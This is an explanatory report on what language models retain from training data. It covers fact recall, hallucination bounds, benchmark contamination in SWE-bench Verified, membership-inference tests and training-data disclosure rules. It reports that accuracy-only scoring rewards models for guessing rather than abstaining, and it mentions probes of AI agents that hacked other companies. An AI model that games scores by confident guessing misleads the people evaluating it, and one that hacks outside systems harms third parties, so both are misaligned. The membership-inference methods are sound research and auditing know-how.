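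If they are right, a birthday that appears on one web page might leave almost no trace in the model by the end of training. A user who found that page in the training data could reasonably trust it, but would have little reason to trust the model's answer.

### Stored facts that a question does not retrieve

A model can also memorize a text and still be unable to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) created biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained a small model on the biographies until it could reproduce them almost perfectly, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

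The model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly when trained on one biography per person, and 96.6% when trained on five versions of each biography that differed in wording and sentence order. With only one version, it did best on birth dates, at 33%, and the birth date always came directly after the name.

Probes of the models' hidden states suggested why. After reading only a person's name, the model trained on single biographies held almost no information about the employer. That information appeared only after the model had read the sentences before the employer in the biography. The model had apparently linked the employer to a particular sequence of words (a birth date, then a city, then a university) rather than to the person, and a question that contains only the name does not supply that sequence. In the model trained on five shuffled versions, probes could read all six attributes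 almost perfectly from the hidden state at the name.

Even with one biography per person, accuracy reached 86.6% on half of the people when the researchers mixed questions about the other half into the initial training. Including varied biographies of some people also helped the model retrieve facts about people who had only one. Web text contains many questions and many varied accounts of famous people, so a commercial model should do better than the 9.7% on facts that appear in only one wording.

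The best recent evidence on large models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, in which Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. They then asked four questions without that text. For the Oasis fact, two were about where the band played its first gig, and two were about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

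By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered directly, and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Rarity affected recall much more than storage. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results for the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages were:

| | Most visited pages | Least visited pages |
|---|---|---|
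| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from how the two were defined. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four questions. The Wikipedia text may also have contained clues, although the researchers tried to exclude answers that a model could guess. Still, by reasoning, the newer models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. This difference makes it more likely that the storage test detected facts the models had stored.

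Wikipedia's facts are relatively prominent, and many also appear elsewhere. The results therefore show that training on a text is not enough for a model to recall it reliably, but they do not show that current models have stored most of what appears on a single obscure page.

### Estimating what is missing from what appears once

Kalai and Vempala use a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how much is missing from the training text for arbitrary facts. If a statement chosen at random from a collection contains a fact that appears nowhere else in the collection, that fact would be new to someone who had read all the other statements. The share of statements whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source will contain a new fact.

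Suppose that each statement has probability p of giving a particular fact. The chance that N statements all miss the fact is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the fact adds p(1 − p)ᴺ to the expected share of future statements that are new. It adds p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ to the expected share of statements seen exactly once. These two amounts differ by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for a rare fact.

Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. If questions about birthdays come from the same distribution as the text, an estimated 2,000 / 10,000 = 20% of them will concern someone whose birthday is missing from the text. A model that always gives a date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right about such a person, so it will be wrong on about 0.2 × 364/365, or just under 20%, of all the questions. An ideal model would remember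 the birthdays of all 2,000 people seen once, and its errors would concern people whose birthdays were missing.

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem that also allows for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer. If s is the share seen once, then with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term allows for chance in the sample, and δ measures miscalibration. With N = 10,000, the third term is about 0.90, so the right-hand side is negative and the 20% is only an estimate, not a proven minimum. With 100 million statements and the same share seen once, the term falls to about 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model must have an error rate of at least 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can do nearly that well, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example.

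δ is the difference between how often the model gives an answer to which it assigns a probability above 1/364 and how often the real text gives one of those same answers. Suppose that the real text always states a date, and that the model correctly recalls every birthday in its training data. If it spreads its probability evenly over the year for everyone else, both figures are 80%, so δ is zero and the error rate is about 20%. If it answers "I don't know" for everyone else, the model's figure rises to 100% while the text's stays at 80%. δ is then 0.2, which reduces the bound to zero, and the model makes no errors.

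A base model is unlikely to learn this second policy from pretraining alone, because pretraining rewards it for matching the text. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, rescaling the probabilities of those answers would improve the model's predictions. Training should therefore push δ towards zero.

### How much does the bound prove?

The theorem assumes that the correct answers are random and independent of one another, that the training text contains no errors, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the text. Real data violate all of these assumptions. A model would make more errors if web pages gave false dates, or if users asked about obscure people more often than web pages mention them. It would make fewer if the text contained indirect clues, such as a dated post about somebody's party.

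*Innovation* (2026) finds that the original 2023 version of the bound weakens as the training text grows, and eventually guarantees nothing, unless we assume that no unseen statement is far more probable than the average one. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in practice and drew only qualitative conclusions, because the strength of each factor varied considerably with the data and with the type and size of the model. The 20% figure is not a forecast for any particular chatbot.

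The bound allows for a learner that remembers everything after seeing it once, so real models can also do much worse than the bound. BLOOM, for example, was wrong on most trivia questions that had about ten relevant documents. Kalai and Vempala noted that most publications are mentioned many times, so models don't statistically have to invent references, and they suggested limited capacity as one possible cause. Smith and colleagues found that larger models gave better references on the same topics, which fits that suggestion.

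Despite its title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* accepts that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. A system that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never invents anything. But *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system can avoid all errors by never answering, so what matters is how many questions it can answer correctly while making no errors.

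Abstaining can discard many correct answers when a model's confidence does not separate them from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a simulation in which a well-calibrated model was wrong 25% of the time. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its valid answers.

Most tests also give models no reason to abstain. A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" scores nothing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, more than 4,000 short factual questions. When each model answered twice and abstained if its answers conflicted, it made fewer errors but scored lower on accuracy. The researchers then stated in the question how they would score errors and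 abstentions. Under that scoring, all four models did better when they could abstain in this way. When they could not, and each error carried a penalty of 3 or 9 points, every model scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects to treating hallucination as a calibration problem, because a model that abstains avoids a false statement but still lacks the fact, so the user's task fails. The user also cannot calculate the share of facts that appear once in the training text without access to that text.

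### Recall or reasoning?

Hidden training data also makes correct answers harder to interpret. A model may correctly answer that 572 < 120,523 because it has learned to compare numbers or because that line was in its training text. Only the first explanation gives us reason to expect correct answers about other pairs of numbers, and someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which explanation is true.

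The same problem affects benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. If a benchmark's questions or solutions were in the training text, which is known as contamination, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a prominent example. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. The projects and the fixes written by human programmers are public.

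In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. Engineers audited 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, but its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

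Many of the flawed tests checked for details that the problem description did not mention. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used another name would fail, while a model that had memorized the original fix could pass.

OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company's staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem description did not clearly call for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of Django, the software in question.

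OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over as many as 15 turns per problem, to see what they remembered. All three reproduced the original fixes or details of the descriptions for some problems. Claude quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini gave the exact change to a pattern for checking usernames, given little more than the problem's identification number. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker evidence of memory because the prompt included a hint that nearly gave away the fix.

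This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it does not show how many points contamination added to their scores. Such memory can still be useful. For example, knowing when Django gained a parameter helps anyone who works with Django. But it doesn't help with code that has never been public, so a company choosing a model for its private code would learn little from a score that depends on it.

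Epoch AI's version of the test blocks internet access and deletes the later history of each project so a model cannot look up the human solution, but neither measure removes what the model learned in training. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and it is investing in tests that experts write privately. A company can do the same on a small scale by testing a model on bugs from its own unpublished code.

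## Can a user find out whether a text was in the training data?

A user with only a chat window can rarely find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Membership inference, which tries to work this out from the model's behaviour, works better for people who can see the model's probabilities, and much better on a set of texts than on a single one. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces the idea to genomics, where an attacker could tell from published statistics whether a person's genome was in the underlying database. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested it on classifiers from commercial services run by companies such as Google and Amazon. One of the datasets contained hospital discharges, so learning that somebody's record was in it could reveal that they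 had been a patient.

People usually ask whether a text was in a language model's training data because of concerns about copyright, privacy or benchmark contamination. The tester must already have the text, so the method can check a suspicion but can't list what a model was trained on. For example, someone who has found a web page with Adam Kalai's birthday could test whether the page was in the training data, but would no longer need the model for the date.

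### Scoring a text

Nearly all the tests rely on the fact that training on a text makes a model give higher probabilities to its tokens. The tester calculates a score from those probabilities, and counts the text as a "member" of the training data if the score passes a threshold. Suppose that a text has five tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01. The main scores, as Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) define them in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, use these numbers differently:

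| Score | Calculation | Result in the example | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average of −ln p over all tokens | 1.26 nats | Token probabilities |
| Zlib | Loss divided by the size of the text after compression | Depends on the wording | Token probabilities |
| Min-K% | Average of −ln p over the least likely K% of tokens | 4.61 nats for K = 20 | Token probabilities |
| Reference | Loss minus another model's loss on the same text | −0.32 nats, if the other model gives the last token 0.002 and agrees on the rest | Token probabilities from two models |

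For every score in the table, a lower value suggests that the text was in the training data. The plain loss can be misleading because some texts, such as a list of multiples of five, are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. The zlib score, named after a common compression program, corrects for this because repetitive text also compresses well. Min-K% is based on the idea that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities.

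The most direct correction is to compare the model's loss with that of a reference model, a similar model that never trained on the text. If the reference model predicts the text equally well, a low loss is not evidence that the text was in the training data. Subtracting the two losses amounts to taking a likelihood ratio. In the example, the model gives the whole text five times the probability that the reference model does. The ideal reference would be the same model trained on the same data without the text.

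A chatbot's user normally has none of these inputs. The service returns text without probabilities, and the company may not disclose how its model splits text into tokens. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, therefore estimate the probabilities by repeated sampling. For each word in a text, they give the model the preceding words, ask for the next word many times and count how often the right one comes up, with partial credit for words of similar meaning. They repeat the process with example texts placed in front, once with texts known to be in the training data and once with texts known not to be, and compare the results. Even at ten samples per word, the three runs take about 960 samples for a 32-word text.

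On short texts from Wikipedia, the method had an AUC of 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.66 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, it caught 67%, 37% and 22% of members, respectively. The members and non-members came from different years, so the method may have partly detected differences between the years, and even the GPT-5-Chat results may not show that the test is usable.

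### When members are old and non-members are new

The texts come from WikiMIA-25, a benchmark that Yi and Li (2026) introduced in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*. The member texts are about events added to Wikipedia in 2015 and 2016, and current models have very probably trained on them. The non-member texts date from March to September 2025, a period Yi and Li chose as too recent to be in the models' training data. The labels are probably right, but someone who had never used any of the models could sort the texts into the same two groups by date.

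In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" classifiers, which use the texts but have no access to a model. They tested them on the original WikiMIA, whose members predate 2017 and whose non-members date from 2023 or later. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best published attack identified 43.2% of members, while a rule based on the latest date mentioned in each text identified 52.3%. A classifier that learned which words were typical of each group identified 94.7%.

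Blind methods also beat the best published results on the other seven datasets that Das and colleagues examined, though sometimes only narrowly. On a collection of Gutenberg books, blind methods identified 55.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 18.8% for the best attack. The margin was smallest, 2.7% to 2.5%, on a dataset designed to avoid the problem by comparing scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. Even a month apart, the papers differed in wording. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and its name was one of two terms that were about 25 times as common in the March papers.

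These results mean that a high score on such a dataset is no evidence that an attack detects membership. The published attacks might still detect it, since an attack could respond to both a text's date and its membership.

Niu and colleagues' own checks suggest that dates may explain much of their method's success. On the original WikiMIA, the method had an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62 for one open model without example texts, and about 0.85 with examples of both members and non-members. The example members were old Wikipedia texts and the non-members were new ones, so the comparison may largely measure which period a text resembles. When the researchers used correctly labelled examples from GitHub instead, the AUC fell to 0.57. Their main results include no blind classifier, so it is unclear how much of the 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat comes from membership.

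### Comparisons without the date problem

Duan and colleagues avoided the difference in dates by using the Pile, a public dataset with separate training and test portions, and the Pythia models trained on it. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every score and every kind of text except code from GitHub. On the Pile as a whole, the best AUC for the largest model (12 billion parameters) was 0.558, from the score that uses a reference model.

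They give two main reasons for this. Language models train on enormous datasets and usually see each text about once, so a single text leaves little trace. The distinction between members and non-members is also unclear. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia texts also occurred somewhere in the training portion, and for GitHub the figure was 76.9%. When the researchers changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in a member, the tests confidently classed it as a non-member, but someone whose medical details appear in the training data with one word changed would probably still consider them included.

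Removing the overlap can introduce a new flaw, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench*. Suppose a rare document exists in two copies. Deduplication removes one if both land in the training portion, but keeps both if they land in the test portion and the researchers compare that portion only with the training data. The two portions then differ for a reason unrelated to the model. An earlier study found that a blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on some splits of this kind.

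Wang and colleagues instead use the order of training. They take a copy of a model that its developer saved partway through training, and count the texts it has already processed as members and the texts still to come as non-members. Because the developer shuffled the data beforehand, the groups differ only by chance, and blind classifiers had AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505. Six published attacks had AUCs of 0.487 to 0.513 on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly above 0.5. The standard errors were about 0.013, so the test could have missed a true AUC of 0.52, but an effect that small would be of no practical use for checking a single text.

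*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat more when it tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. Members and non-members were matched on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The blind classifier had an average AUC of 0.50, as expected for well-matched groups. The best attacks, including the simple zlib score, averaged 0.68. Zlib averaged 0.59 on pretraining data but 0.78 on data from mid-training, a later stage that uses more carefully selected text. The difference came mainly from curated mathematics problems such as those in GSM8K. A developer looking for a contaminated mathematics benchmark may therefore have a better chance than an author looking for an article. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42, so the effect of a careless comparison can easily exceed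 the real signal.

### Would better reference models help?

Most of these tests use no reference model, or only a rough one. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether that was why the tests did so badly. They trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model was trained on a random half of a collection of web texts, so any given text was in the training data of about half the models. The test compares the target model's loss on a text with two sets of losses, one from reference models trained on that text and one from reference models that were not.

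The comparison is more informative when the losses vary less within each set. Suppose a text's loss averages 2.9 in models trained on it and 3.0 in the others, and the target model's loss is 2.9. If the losses in each set follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, a loss of 2.9 is 7.4 times as probable for a model trained on the text as for one that wasn't. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it is only 1.13 times as probable, which is almost no evidence.

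Hayes and colleagues attacked models that had trained once on the amount of text usually recommended for their size. With 128 reference models for each target, the AUC was always below 0.7 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. It was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters and lowest, at 0.547, for one with 489 million. The largest model, with about 1 billion, had an AUC of 0.553. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 made almost no difference in the one case they tried. Repeating training data had a larger effect, raising the AUC for a model with 44 million parameters from 0.620 to 0.744 when it trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

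Tests that use good reference models can therefore detect traces that simpler scores miss, but even this test, which takes a great deal of computation, is only moderately accurate on models trained in the ordinary way. The models in the experiment were all small by current standards. Users could not repeat it with a commercial model, because they would have to train many models of similar size on similar data.

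### A coin flip for every document

The most informative experiment so far reran part of a real model's training. AI2, the research institute that developed OLMo 2, has released the model's training data and the random seed that determines its order. The version with 1 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and then went through a mid-training stage of 50 billion. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the mid-training stage with a small change:

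1. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in a pair came from the same type of source and were similar in length and in how well the model could already predict them.
2. For each pair, a coin flip decided which document to insert into the training data and which to hold out.
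3. They trained the model with the official recipe and the official data order, replacing 0.135% of the tokens with the inserted documents.
4. They compared the result with the model that AI2 had trained from the same seed. Apart from the replaced passages, the two models had processed identical data in the same order.

AI2's model served as the control, a nearly ideal reference model that no outsider would have for a commercial system. For each inserted document, the researchers calculated how much higher its average log probability per token was in the new model than in the control. They then subtracted the same figure for its held-out partner. The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model was trained on the inserted document once and a search for copied passages of at least 40 words found no evidence of earlier training on either document.

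Training on a document once raised its log probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so chance can't explain the effect. But the difference varied a lot from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, which is larger than the effect itself. Detection therefore depended heavily on the reference model:

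| What the tester has | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model's loss | 0.519 | 1.4% | – |
| The model as it was before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| A rerun on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The control | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

All the scores that use no reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance. The highest was 0.566, and Min-K% had 0.527. Since the matched texts were equally easy to predict beforehand, this suggests that such scores mostly measure how predictable a text is. It may also help explain why Shi and colleagues, who did not match their texts on difficulty, found higher figures for some of the same scores.

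A rerun in a different order was nearly as useful as the control, so a tester doesn't need the developer's exact random seed. But the test still requires the developer's data, and anyone who has that can usually search it for the text directly.

When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of source, they detected 52.0% of the StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers, at the same 1% false-positive rate. The average effect was similar for both types but varied more among the papers. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its random noise raised the overall detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8% with a single threshold, and from 16.5% to 31.4% with separate ones. Setting separate thresholds requires texts from each source that the model definitely did not train on.

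### What a positive result is worth

An AUC of 0.767 may look respectable, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular accusation is right. That depends on how common members are among the texts being tested. Take the test that catches 3.8% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, and apply it to 10,000 texts:

| Members among the 10,000 texts | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
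|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 3.8 | 99 | About 4% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 190 | 50 | About 79% |

An alarm multiplies the odds of membership by 3.8 in both cases. A user who already had good reason to suspect a text can then be fairly confident, but a user who scans a large archive gets mostly false alarms. Even in the favourable case, the test misses more than 96% of members, so the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence that a text was not in the training data.

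A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the plain comparison with the control caught only 0.19% of members, so a flag multiplied the odds of membership by less than 2. The version that corrects for noise caught 2.94%, but most of the documents it flagged at a 1% false-positive rate were long papers.

### Many documents at once

Evidence that is too weak for one document becomes stronger when averaged over several. The difference within a single pair averages 0.0221 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. For the average of 13 pairs, the standard deviation falls to 0.0309/√13, or about 0.0086, so the expected difference is more than 2.5 standard deviations. Banaei and colleagues calculate that with 13 pairs, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would detect training on the collection 80% of the time.

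A one-in-twenty chance of a false accusation is high for a lawsuit. By the same approximation, lowering it to one in a thousand would take about 31 pairs, a modest number for a newspaper or an academic publisher. Forming the pairs is harder, because the publisher must match each suspect article with a comparable one that was definitely not in the training data.

The test can be confidently wrong if the comparison texts are poorly chosen. Training on thousands of arXiv papers made the model better at predicting arXiv papers in general. Held-out papers gained 0.0421 nats per token over the control, and papers inserted into the training data gained only 0.0232 more. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 held-out arXiv papers with held-out StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers would not help, because the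 difference between the two sources does not average out.

### Copies, forgetting and later training

Repeated texts are much easier to detect. For arXiv papers, the average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 nats per token for one copy to 0.159 for eight and 0.726 for 32. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test caught about 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies. They suggest that a widely reproduced article is a much better candidate for testing than a page that exists in one place. But the test can't show which website a copy came from, which may matter if only some of the sites had permission to publish it.

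Much of the effect disappears as training continues, as it did for the invented facts that Chang and colleagues inserted into an earlier OLMo model. For documents inserted in the first sixth of the mid-training stage, at most 21% of the peak effect remained at the end. Yet these documents were about as detectable as later ones. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, falls to zero during this stage, so the early documents had a larger effect to begin with.

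A chatbot also goes through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through AI2's full post-training recipe, and 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and the test caught 4.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Most of the evidence therefore remains after post-training, but it is still weak for a single document.

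These results come from one model with 1 billion parameters and one stage of its training. The researchers could not afford to repeat the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, where most of a model's knowledge comes from. A document from early pretraining would have far more time to fade, while a larger model might retain more of it. Duan and colleagues found that attacks tended to work better on larger models, and in Shi and colleagues' tests the average AUC of the zlib score rose from 0.63 for the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters to 0.72 for the one with 32 billion. The training text is divided into blocks, and every inserted document began at the start of one, which may have made the documents easier to detect. The researchers planned only the plain comparison with a reference model in advance, and added the tests on collections and the post-training comparison later.

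### From evidence to proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such tests can't provide the kind of proof a judge would need. An author who presents a suspicious score has to show that a model trained without the text would rarely produce such a score, which requires knowing the test's false-positive rate. Measuring that rate directly would mean retraining the model without the text many times, and outsiders have neither the full training data nor the money.

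Researchers have proposed several substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with each. Texts written after the model's training differ in date from the training texts, which is the flaw in WikiMIA. Texts from just before and just after the official cutoff are more alike, but cutoffs are not always accurate. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some later material. A developer may also have collected a particular website long before the cutoff, in which case the site's articles from just before the cutoff could not have been in the data.

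Another proposed test compares the probabilities that a model gives to a published text and to its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how this test could fail. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data, the model would still give a higher probability to the version with Harry Potter, because it was trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about him. The test would wrongly indicate that the novels were in the training data. The gains among held-out arXiv papers show a similar effect in practice, since related texts can raise the probability of a text that the model was not trained on.

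The argument is strongest for commercial models. With a fully open model, someone could repeat the training and estimate the false-positive rate, as Banaei and colleagues did for one stage of training. Some decisions also require less proof than a court case would. For example, a company with moderate evidence that a benchmark is contaminated may reasonably switch to another one.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. The first uses a canary, a random string that an author hides in a page before publishing it. The author later calculates the model's loss on that string and on all the other strings that could have been drawn. If the model never trained on the canary, its place in the ranking is a matter of chance, so

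false-positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible strings and the test requires the canary to have one of the k lowest losses. A random nine-digit number has a billion possibilities. If the true number is among the 10 million with the lowest losses, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. The random draw does the same job as the coin flip in the OLMo 2 experiment, and since nobody quotes or discusses a meaningless number, it avoids the Harry Potter problem.

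A canary that appears only once in the training data may affect the model too little to detect, but the author could repeat it on many pages. The method still requires access to the model's probabilities, and it does not help with texts that are already online.

The second kind of proof is a watermark. An author uses a secret random key to favour certain words in a text, and later checks whether the model has learned the same bias. According to Zhang and colleagues, this can work when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. But 5% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 would be 750 billion, far more than any author or publisher produces. The method therefore seems more practical for a small dataset used in fine-tuning.

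The third is extraction, in which a short prompt leads the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word. It is the only one of the three that a chatbot user can try on an ordinary text that is already public. OpenAI used evidence of this kind when it questioned models about the fixes in SWE-bench Verified. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, but a summary is not enough to show that a book was in the training data, because a model could learn to summarize it from its Wikipedia page.

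Extracting a passage from a model shows that it was in the training data in some form, but not where the developer got it. A failed attempt is very weak evidence that the text was absent, because a model can train on a text without being able to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted and how well their membership test worked on it.

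## What do developers disclose about training data, and would more disclosure help?

Most developers of commercial models disclose little about their training data, and their summaries are too general to show whether a particular text was included. The broadest comparison is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It scored 13 companies on their main model, giving one point for each of 100 kinds of information the company disclosed. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. This edition, from December 2025, is the latest on the index's home page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

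The fall from 58 overstates the decline in transparency, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter. They also added four low-scoring companies, without which the average would be about 49. But some companies did become more secretive. For example, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

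Training data was among the weakest areas. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its data, including the largest public datasets and licensed sources it used. Five cover the data's properties: its size, languages and subject areas, whether outsiders can access it, and whether they could rebuild it from the description.

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
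| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Without IBM, the averages would be 25% and 8%. Meta and DeepSeek let anyone download their models' weights, but size was the only property of their training data that they disclosed. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers could not rule out contamination.

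### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to datos.gob.es (2025), a Spanish government site. Providers must follow a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". They must list the websites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. They can give the size and composition of the data in broad ranges. The campaign group Open Future had proposed exact figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* calls the result watered down.

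Someone who has found a web page with Adam Kalai's birthday could look for the page's website in such a list. If the site is listed, the developer collected some of its pages, but perhaps not that one. If the site is missing, it may still have supplied some text, but less than the listed sites did.

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted developers that had not published the training-data form. Fines can reach 3% of annual turnover. But according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies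 as probes loom* (2026), the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that may open this month concern AI agents that hacked other companies, not training data.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and grades 64 of them from A+ to F. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1's got a C and a D+. The summary for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, got an A and an A+. As recently as March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI, so the prospect of enforcement may have had some effect. The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. Six of these come from IBM and Writer, two of the three companies with the highest scores in the Transparency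 Index.

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The topics include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law sets no penalties of its own, but the state could probably enforce it under unfair competition law.

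xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that ruling on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. Developers must comply with the law in the meantime.

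### Looking for one text in a summary

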